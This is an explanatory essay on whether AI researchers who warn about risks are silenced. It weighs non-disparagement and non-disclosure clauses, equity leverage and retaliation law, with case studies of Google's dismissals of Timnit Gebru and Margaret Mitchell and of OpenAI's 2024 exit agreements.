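# Are AI researchers being silenced? How labs, the press and governments treat people who warn about AI risk

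## What counts as silencing, and how a claim of it can be checked

Since about 2020, people who build or study artificial intelligence have accused AI companies of using contracts, dismissals, publication rules and legal threats to stop them from speaking about AI's dangers. Some work or worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are academics and campaigners. The companies often reply that they are protecting trade secrets or enforcing ordinary workplace rules, and that staff can raise concerns internally.

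Many of these complaints reach the public through major newspapers and broadcasters, but this doesn't rule out silencing, because the same contract clause can fail to stop one employee, lead another to speak only anonymously and keep a third quiet altogether. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Sofia Liguori, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC in October 2026 that she is barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She had already resigned, and she spoke in defiance of her contract. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that two people who still worked there would talk to The Washington Post about the same restriction only anonymously, because they feared action from the company.

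### Five meanings of the word

The clearest form of silencing is a contract that forbids speech. A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information, and would forbid an engineer from saying, "The model due out in March failed two of its internal safety tests." A non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even when it is based only on public information. It would forbid the engineer from saying, "The company cares more about beating its rivals than about safety."

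The U.S. Congress's *Speak Out Act* (2022) defines both nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses. The Act stops courts from enforcing either kind of clause in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, if the parties agreed to it before the dispute arose. It defines a non-disparagement clause as one that bars negative statements, with no exception for true ones. The Act still lets employers protect trade secrets, so a legislature can evidently restrict these clauses without ending all confidentiality.

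Labs have a serious case for secrecy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) warns that a leak from an outside review could expose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training know-how, with consequences for national security. That risk supports non-disclosure agreements but not a ban on criticism, which a company has to defend on other grounds, such as sparing both sides a public quarrel.

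Non-disclosure agreements can also hide harm. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a reposted law-review article from about 2019, describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers (insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger) to have risked liability for breaking such an agreement. Wylie revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested roughly 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed.

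People also speak of silencing when an employer punishes someone for having spoken, which is usually called retaliation. Dismissal is only its most visible form. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, considers whether an action would deter a reasonable person from complaining. Its examples include asking coworkers to watch a complainant and raising her workload to five or six times that of her colleagues.

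Because publishing is part of a researcher's job, a company can leave its researchers free to talk and still restrain them by deciding what goes out under their names. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) gives an example from finance. Trevor Murray wrote market research at UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. Two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to make the reports more helpful to their business. He told his supervisor, who advised him to write what the business line wanted. UBS dismissed him shortly afterwards. Murray could point to the certification requirement as a standard, but where no rule requires independence, it is much harder to tell suppression from ordinary editing.

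Self-censorship, or the chilling effect, is silence caused by fear of punishment, whether or not anyone is ever punished. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, wrote that colleagues were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes him alongside Google's reply that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Both statements could be true, because a safe channel to a manager doesn't give staff permission to speak publicly, and staff may distrust a channel even if it works well. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the obstacles to outside review of a lab, but they also expect some staff to tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

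In its loosest use, "silencing" covers people whom a company hears and then ignores. Alex Turner, who quit Google DeepMind over its dealings with the Pentagon, wrote in Transformer, an online publication about AI, that he had sent the lab's then chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, never replied. Nobody restrained Turner, so calling this silencing stretches the word a good deal. But employees who see a careful proposal go unanswered may decide not to write another. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at well-known whistleblowers across many industries and found that doubt about whether anyone would act on a report was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases.

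### Why equity gives a company a hold over people who leave

A contract's force depends on the penalty for breaking it, and at a frontier lab that penalty can be very large. Labs pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units, which employees earn in stages. The part already earned is called vested equity. Someone who leaves a publicly traded company can generally sell vested shares on the stock exchange. A private company's shares have no such market, so the holder usually has to wait for a sale that the company arranges or allows, and may depend on its goodwill for years after leaving.

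The company can then threaten to cancel a former employee's equity, claiming a right to do so, or to exclude them from the next sale. The Information reports that until 2024 OpenAI required people who left to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, and that it has since removed this policy.

Such a threat works even if it would probably fail in court. If a departing employee has $2 million in vested equity and sees a one-in-ten chance that the company would act on the clause and win, one critical interview has an expected cost of $200,000, before lawyers' fees. These figures are invented, but real ones may be higher. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. They add that AI is a tight-knit industry, where a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a career.

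Equity can also discourage criticism without any threat, because a former employee whose savings are in a lab's shares loses money if her warning scares investors away.

### Questions that test a claim

A claim of silencing becomes checkable once it is broken into particulars:

1. What did the person say, and to whom? A remark to a manager, a memo to the board and a leak to a newspaper put different rules in play.
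2. What restraint applied? It may be a clause, a dismissal, a refusal to let a paper out, or only the fear of one of these.
3. What reason did the company give, and did it keep to that reason?
4. What do the documents show? A signed contract, a dismissal letter or an email from the time is worth more than either side's later recollection.
5. What happened afterwards, to the person and to the policy? A company may withdraw a clause for new staff and leave it in every existing contract.

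The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group founded in Berlin to support insiders at AI companies, ran a campaign asking those companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* and The Information both report that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. The speech and the restraint are both clear, but neither account names the company, so outsiders can't ask it for its reasons or compare the letter with what the campaign did. Readers can reasonably believe that the letter exists, but they can't judge whether it was bullying or a response to a real overstep.

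### Dismissal after a complaint

The third and fourth questions matter most when someone has lost a job. Suppose a researcher complains about safety in March and the lab dismisses her in April. The timing is suspicious, and US courts treat it as evidence. It isn't proof, because a person who complains can also do poor work, break rules or be laid off.

EEOC guidance addresses this problem with short examples about discrimination complaints, but the same reasoning applies here. A claim against a private employer succeeds only if the company would not have acted "but for" a retaliatory motive. In one example, an office manager asks on social media for an employment lawyer, her managers see the post, and the company dismisses her. Her claim fails because she had run up extensive unauthorised overtime and repeatedly broken finance procedures that the company enforced against other people, and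 it had already disciplined her in writing. In another, managers admit that they were "mad" at an employee for filing a discrimination charge. She still loses, because she admitted that she had repeatedly broken safety rules, and the company had warned her before she filed the charge that further violations could lead to her dismissal.

A dismissal can be retaliation even if the employee did break company policy. The same guidance describes a saleswoman with more than a decade of excellent appraisals who gives evidence for a colleague's harassment complaint. Shortly after learning of this, the store dismisses her for swapping a shift without 48 hours' notice. She did break the rule, but so did everyone else, and managers had commonly let it pass. That leniency, together with the timing of her dismissal, could support a finding of retaliation.

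The useful evidence is how the company treated other people who did the same thing and what it had put in writing before the complaint. If the employer's reason changes between the dismissal meeting and the legal filing, that counts against the employer unless it can credibly explain the change, for instance by pointing to facts that came to light later. The claim fails if nobody involved in the decision knew about the complaint.

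The outcome of a claim also depends on who has to prove what. Murray sued UBS under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects staff of listed companies who report fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that under this law, the employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. The employee does not have to prove that anyone bore him ill will. An employee could therefore win under Sarbanes-Oxley and lose under the "but for" test on the same facts, so a verdict alone is weaker evidence of a company's motives than it may seem.

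AI cases are more complicated than the shift-swap example, because a researcher who shows an internal safety memo to an outsider both raises a concern and breaks a confidentiality rule. If the company dismisses her, it can truthfully cite the rule even though she is also right that it dismissed her for warning people. The dispute is then about whether the rule should cover such a memo and whether the company enforces it as strictly against leaks that make it look good, so looking for a hidden motive won't resolve it.

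### The people nobody hears from

Even perfectly documented public cases could not establish how common silencing is, because they leave out everyone who was successfully silenced.

Beri and Baker acknowledge this difficulty in their own data. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with dates from 1978 to 2020. Whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57 to 67% of the cases, depending on how unclear records are counted. Only 13% sought anonymity. But the lists held only famous people whose reports had got through, and Beri and Baker think that fame explains much of the low figure for anonymity, since an unnamed source makes a poorer news story. The retaliation figure could be too high, because sackings attract reporters, or too low, because employees whom a quiet threat stopped from reporting never reach the lists.

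A list of famous cases misses many reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Beri and Baker, and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Silence is even harder to count. When it passed the Speak Out Act, the US Congress cited an estimate that 87 to 94% of people who experience sexual harassment never file a formal complaint. Such an estimate requires information about people who had something to report and didn't, so it can't come from complaints alone.

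AIWI is collecting such information about AI through an anonymous survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has promised a report. The survey will have its own selection problem, because the most frightened employees may not answer a whistleblowing group and the most contented may not bother.

Counts of public cases are least reliable for comparing companies. A lab with no public critics may treat dissent well, or it may have frightened everyone into silence. Employees may feel safest speaking out at a lab that has many critics.

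### Two groups of critics

The people who do speak warn about different things. One group, often called AI ethics, focuses on harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit. The other, usually called AI safety, has historically concentrated on keeping increasingly capable systems under control. Many in it worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a focus on injustice and tangible harms with a focus on anticipating risks from AI capabilities.

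*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety to safety engineering and to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk. It traces AI ethics to older traditions of research on the social effects of algorithms, which gained momentum as deployed systems began to do visible damage. Some people in the two fields openly confront each other, some ignore each other or work side by side on separate problems, and others deliberately try to cooperate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues for joint research programmes and venues.

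Some of the friction is over who is to blame. Liguori, who resigned over military uses of AI, said in an interview that the danger lay in "a specific human choice" to deploy systems without limits. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that she thinks attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for what they are deciding now. If she and a colleague who fears runaway superintelligence signed the same non-disparagement clause, it would bind them equally.

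Critics' legal positions may differ depending on what they warn about. One who finds that a hiring tool rejects women can point to a law against discrimination, while one who thinks next year's model could escape human control may have no broken law to report. That makes it harder to qualify under statutes that protect certain disclosures.

Both depend on inside knowledge. Katyal describes a complaint that Facebook's advertising system let employers show job adverts only to men. The civil-liberties lawyers who brought it had trouble finding plaintiffs, since a woman who never saw an advert couldn't know it existed. A dangerous result in a test of an unreleased model is even more hidden, because perhaps nobody outside the lab knows that the test took place.

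## Google's AI ethics researchers, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in late 2020 involved hardly any inside knowledge. She and her co-authors had written a review of published research, and Google's public objections were about the review's quality and balance and did not mention trade secrets.

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team of about a dozen people with Margaret Mitchell, its founder. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* recalls her best-known work, a 2018 study which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made very few mistakes with white men. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had been Google's first Black woman research scientist and that her two years there had been "constant fighting".

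### What the paper argued

A language model learns to predict words by training on a very large body of text. As these models grew quickly, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether the models had become too big, and wanted developers to weigh the drawbacks before training larger ones.

The paper also discusses the environmental effects of training language models. It cites an estimate that one especially demanding training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Training BERT, a Google model, took far less energy, roughly as much as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also asked who suffers the environmental damage, noting that people in the Maldives and Sudan face floods while nobody was building large language models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

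The training data creates other problems, because more text doesn't guarantee a wider range of views. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the problem worse. Developers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which probably also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting no more text than developers can properly document.

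"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compares language models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without any reference to meaning. According to the paper, readers supply the meaning themselves, which makes fluent mistakes easy to believe. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

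Much of this drew on other people's findings. But MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), based on a draft Emily Bender supplied, pointed out that BERT also powered Google's search engine. Google therefore had a commercial reason to dislike the paper, as well as an ordinary interest in its accuracy.

### The order to withdraw it

Gebru said she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before she wrote it, and had asked more than 30 researchers for comments. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, called her to a meeting at less than three hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but Google wouldn't tell her who had written them. She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply. The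 following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account in an email that Platformer published in full. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper one day before the deadline, and that it was submitted to the conference without their comments. He said that a group from several departments later reviewed it and decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". He also said that the paper ignored research on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias.

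Both accounts of the timing could be true. Gebru may have warned the policy staff months ahead and still filed the paper for formal review a day before the deadline. Dean also said the paper had been approved for submission, so someone at Google had apparently cleared it before the later review went against it.

His complaint about missing research is weaker. MIT Technology Review found 128 references in the draft, including several on shrinking models and measuring their bias, although the authors argued that such efforts had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The published version covers efficiency at some length, but the authors were still revising it in January 2021, so it can't show what the reviewers saw.

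Even if Dean was right about the gaps in the paper, authors can usually fill them. Gebru said she kept asking whether Google wanted her to add a section or remove one. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that she was open to suggestions for more references, and the conference would have run its own peer review. Dean wrote that the authors had received feedback explaining the decision. By Gebru's account, though, nobody offered her a revision that would have let the Google authors keep their names on the paper, which makes the episode hard to describe as ordinary editing.

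### Did she resign?

Gebru replied with conditions for staying. According to Dean, she wanted the exact feedback and the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and wrote that she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date".

She also wrote to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies, and told its members to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, no leader would face consequences for ignoring them. She complained that women made up only about 14% of the organisation's hires that year, and described the order to retract her paper, which she called silencing. She suggested pressure from outside the company, citing the Congressional Black Caucus as a body that had forced technology firms to act.

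On 2 December Google cut off Gebru's access to its systems. According to VentureBeat, she says the company told her the reason was an email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google told her staff that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had never offered one and had asked to discuss "a last date" when she got back from holiday.

Both sides therefore agree that she had raised the possibility of leaving, but they disagree about who ended her employment. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprinted Reuters investigation, reports Google's position that it "accepted and expedited" her resignation. Google thus acknowledged bringing the date forward, and if Gebru quoted its message correctly, it did so because of what she had written to her colleagues. An employee who says she'll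 leave unless her employer meets certain terms has put her job at risk, but she hasn't agreed to leave immediately.

Google's objection to Gebru's email has some merit. A company can reasonably expect more restraint from a manager than from other staff, and she had encouraged people to seek outside pressure on their employer. But Dean made the email sound harsher than it was by telling staff that she had asked hundreds of them to stop work on diversity programmes. She had asked them to stop producing documents and concentrate on holding leaders accountable.

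The email combined a grievance about the paper with older ones about the treatment of women and Black employees, so it is difficult to say which led to Gebru losing her job. She told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think it was "just about this paper" and was still trying to work out what had happened.

### The missing names

The paper came out in March 2021 with four authors, one of whom is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the acknowledgements, Bender and colleagues state that seven people did the work and that some were required by their employer to remove their names. In the next paragraph, they thank Mark Díaz, Ben Hutchinson and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, among many others, for their comments. Six months later, in lecture slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) listed those three and Margaret Mitchell among her collaborators on the work.

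The best-documented restraint in the affair kept some researchers' names off "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper they had contributed to. It denied them public credit but didn't keep the argument from the public, and the dispute probably brought the paper many more readers than it would otherwise have had. In December 2020, Bender had asked MIT Technology Review not to name her Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions. She could speak openly herself because she had a tenured university post, and she worried about "a chilling effect" on ethics research inside companies.

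### The review of "sensitive topics"

Gebru said that Google had interfered with her team's research before. Public relations and policy staff had objected to particular wording and, in her view, watered down results. Three weeks after her exit, Reuters reported that Google had a more formal arrangement. On internal web pages, the company asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. These included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Three employees said the arrangement began in June 2020. It was in addition to the usual check for trade secrets.

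The reason, according to one of the pages, was that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Google declined to comment on the story. Reuters found that officials had asked authors in at least three cases not to show Google's technology in a negative light.

The clearest case involved a study of recommendation systems, which YouTube uses to choose videos for viewers. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from "the real challenges". One author later reported removing every reference to Google products. Reuters found that the authors had raised concerns in a draft that the technology could promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results", but wrote in the published version that it could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity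 of content". The published paper also didn't credit Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

The other two cases are milder. In one, according to one source, reviewers asked for a softer reference to mistakes by Google Translate, but the published paper still mentions the need to fix inaccurate translations. In the other, a team had shown that AI could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the team removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law, but Google still published the finding. The deletion wasn't harmless, because regulators and the people whose data was exposed had an interest in that discussion, though most corporate lawyers would object to a company paper that called the company's own conduct possibly illegal.

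Mitchell told Reuters that if Google stopped researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". Three other staff researchers also believed the company was beginning to interfere with important studies of harm. Google's scientists could cite little more than a statement on the company's website that they had "substantial" freedom, whereas Trevor Murray, the UBS analyst, could cite a securities rule that required his reports to be independent.

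The sensitive-topics review makes Gebru's complaint more plausible, but it doesn't prove how Google handled her case, because Reuters could not establish whether her paper had gone through it. The policy came years before the tighter limits on publication that researchers have described at Google DeepMind. It may also have had effects that comparing drafts could not reveal, since a researcher who expects a long argument with lawyers may choose another subject.

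### Margaret Mitchell and the copied files

Mitchell stayed at Google after Gebru left and criticised the company in public. In January 2021, after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted that he could either try to undo the damage the company had done to Black women or "try to find more Black people to like you".

On 19 January Google began investigating Mitchell and locked her out of its network. Fortune (2021) quotes the company as saying that its systems locked the account automatically after detecting that it had been used to copy out thousands of files and share them with several external accounts. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) cites an unnamed source as saying that Mitchell had been running automated scripts through her own messages to find examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru.

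The two explanations could both be true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule to document a complaint. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, took her side at once, a month before the company finished its investigation. Its 20 January statement, *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), called her suspension and Gebru's firing an attack on people trying to make Google's technology more ethical.

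On 19 February Google dismissed her. *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, a Reuters report carried by the Business Standard, says that a research director and a company lawyer told her team at a meeting called on short notice. They explained very little, according to one person familiar with the meeting. Google said publicly that investigators and a review committee had found several breaches of its conduct and security rules, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", and had recommended disciplinary action.

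Mitchell announced the news by tweeting "I'm fired". BNN Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reports that a minute earlier she had written that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". She did not discuss the files in either tweet, and she did not respond to Reuters. Earlier that month she had published a long memo criticising Google. She wrote it on the day she lost access to her email, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*.

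Google's case against Mitchell is stronger than its case against Gebru. Google gave essentially the same reason in January and February, and copying other employees' private data to outside accounts is a serious matter at any company. The timing still raises suspicion, because she was collecting evidence against her employer and had just criticised its chief executive. Knowing what the files contained, and how Google had treated employees who moved similar files for reasons that didn't embarrass it, would help to decide whether the dismissal was retaliation. If most of the files were her own messages about Gebru, the business-sensitive documents may have been incidental.

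### What followed at Google

Two days after Gebru's exit, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest. By 15 December, more than 2,600 had signed, along with 4,300 people from universities, other companies and civil society. The signatories called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship" and "an act of retaliation". Most of them presumably had no private knowledge of the case, so the numbers are evidence of how staff felt but not of Google's motives. Signing was a risk for Google employees, and Gebru said she worried about it. Some ethics researchers later complained that they received less support than insiders who warned of human extinction.

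In February 2021, Google tried to calm the dispute by putting its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, a Black vice-president of engineering. Grant and Bass (2021) report that she had been working on keeping Google's sites reliable. Axios called her a pioneer of voice calls over the internet but noted that none of her work related directly to AI ethics. News of the appointment reached the press the night before Google told staff.

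Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the day it dismissed Mitchell. It declined to say what the inquiry had found, but announced several changes:

- Pay for vice-presidents and more senior executives would depend partly on diversity and inclusion goals.
- Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures.
- The company would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees.
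- It would streamline the process for approving research papers.

Dean apologised in the same memo, writing that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". He did not address the apology to Gebru, as Gadgets 360 points out. None of the changes on the list would have met her request to know who had rejected her paper and exactly why. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the ethics team, had tweeted the day before the memo that there was "zero accountability" for the previous three months. The diversity measures may also not have been permanent. According to Carrier Management (2025), Google told staff in February 2025 that it would no longer set aspirational hiring goals for diversity, though that policy was separate from the one on executives' pay.

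Several researchers left Google, and AI News (2021) reported that well-known AI experts were leaving within about two months of Gebru's exit. The most senior person to leave was probably Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, whom she described as horrified by her treatment. NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell*, a page of collected headlines, records that he resigned after the two dismissals and that Apple had hired him by May 2021. The timing suggests a connection, but people also change jobs for money or interest.

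Gebru told MIT Technology Review that corporate ethics research needed labour and whistleblower protection, outside oversight of technology companies, and more independent funding. She did not conclude that companies should give it up. She also mentioned a suggestion that academic conferences adopt a "no censorship" code of conduct. Under such a code, a conference could refuse a paper whose authors had been pressured into removing their names. This could have helped her co-authors, but a refusal would also have hurt them by keeping their paper out.

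### Blake Lemoine

In 2022 Google dismissed another employee, Blake Lemoine, after he said publicly that one of its chatbots was sentient, meaning it had experiences of its own. *Stochastic Parrots* had already argued against taking a chatbot's fluent conversation as proof of sentience, warning that people readily imagine a mind behind coherent text, even when a program has produced it without any intention to communicate.

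Even if Lemoine was wrong, it wouldn't follow that Google should have dismissed him for saying what he did, any more than a flaw in Gebru's literature review would have justified cutting off her account. A protection that covered only correct warnings would be nearly useless to employees, who have to decide whether to speak before anyone has settled the question. A dismissal also isn't evidence that the warning was true, because a company may have fair grounds to dismiss an employee who reveals confidential material in making a claim, whether or not the claim is right.

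### The evidence that Google holds

Gebru's account, Dean's email and the published acknowledgements are consistent, so there is no reasonable doubt that Google ordered the paper withdrawn or its staff's names removed. There is also no reasonable doubt that Gebru's employment ended early, since Google itself described the end as expedited. Reuters had the internal correspondence about the changes to the recommendation paper.

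Outsiders depend mainly on Dean's summary for the terms of Gebru's conditional offer to leave. Her supporters infer that Google wanted her gone because of the paper, and the claim that Mitchell took documents that mattered to the business comes from Google. The company has the confidential feedback on the paper, the findings of its inquiry and the list of files that Mitchell copied. It could release the feedback and the findings without exposing anyone's private data if it removed the reviewers' names.

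## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

Outsiders know much more about how OpenAI restrained its former employees than about how Google parted with Gebru, because some of those employees gave their paperwork to a reporter. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that people who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

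The article came out on 17 May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control future AI systems more capable than all of humanity. Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned", and Piper thought the exit agreement explained why former staff were so quiet. That is plausible for many of them, but less so for Leike, who wrote on the morning of the article that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Either he hadn't signed the agreement or he was willing to risk breaking it.

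### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The main document was a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company. Vox published a second report on 22 May, along with some of the documents. According to that report, OpenAI used a separation letter to tell departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested "units", the company's share-like form of equity.

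The promise not to criticise OpenAI was easy to miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the threat to departing employees' equity was near the top of the paperwork and the ban on criticism was a couple of pages later. He knew several people who had signed on their last day without reading it all.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, reproduces the main clauses. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The word "disparaging" was important because defamation law already protects a company against damaging falsehoods. The employee also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and to be liable, with no upper limit,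 for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach.

The post may have read another clause, on interference with OpenAI's business relationships, too broadly, taking it to forbid almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was meant only to stop people from poaching those relationships, and the post's authors conceded that he might be right.

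OpenAI gave departing employees little time to review the termination documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, even though the separation letter gave employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units. One employee asked for another week to review the documents and was told by email that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

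Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California attorney and one of four employment-law experts Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in technology companies, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, but employers more often pay for them, for instance with a bonus. OpenAI offered departing employees nothing new for signing, only the chance to keep equity they had already earned.

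### Blocking a sale instead of cancelling the shares

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead warned him in new documents that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events or other liquidity opportunities". Tender events, or tender offers, are the company-run sales that holders of private shares depend on to cash out.

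Vox pointed out that OpenAI could exclude someone in this way and still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

OpenAI's authority over vested equity came from the incorporation documents of the entity that handles the company's equity. Under these documents, former employees would lose their vested units if they didn't sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and it had the same discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

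A former employee who later worked at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But OpenAI could leave a critic out of the next tender offer without going to court, and the critic would have had to sue to be included.

### Kokotajlo's choice

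Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

AIWI and TIME both value the equity Kokotajlo put at risk at about $2 million. He estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth, which would leave roughly $350,000 in other assets if both figures are right. He told Patel that they were not poor, that two years at OpenAI had left him with plenty of money, and that losing the equity would have made basically no difference to how they lived. A colleague with debts or a sick relative might have had to choose differently.

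Kokotajlo and his wife discussed for some time whether to sign, and took legal advice. The best argument for doing so was that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would never dare to sue him or take his equity. He suspects that many of his colleagues reasoned this way. If so, the agreement most restrained the people who felt bound to keep it. The former employee at METR had never worried about financial penalties, but wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would continue to share confidential information.

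His views about AI also affected the decision. He thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and wondered what use the extra money would be afterwards. He expected his refusal to produce one small news story and some sympathy from people working on AI safety, but he didn't expect OpenAI's own staff to take his side.

Piper's first article said that Kokotajlo had been required to give up his equity, and at the time he believed he had. OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. That promise covered Kokotajlo, so he evidently kept the units he thought he had lost. Patel said that, in retrospect, the threat was obviously a bluff. But Kokotajlo didn't know whether such terms were standard or how the press would react, and he described himself as "so afraid" throughout,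 particularly of breaking the law by accident.

OpenAI had made a more conventional offer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed shortly before Kokotajlo left. As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner had worked there less than a year and had no vested equity, and OpenAI would have let some vest if he had signed. He refused, and Kokotajlo believes he did lose the money. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was in a stronger legal position with Aschenbrenner because it was actually offering him something.

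### What the executives knew

After Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI said this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted on social media that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said it should never have been there. He said OpenAI had never used it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

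Vox's second report made Altman's claim not to have known about the clauses hard to accept without further explanation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice-president of people, had signed a separation letter that stated the threat plainly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the last page were his. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge.

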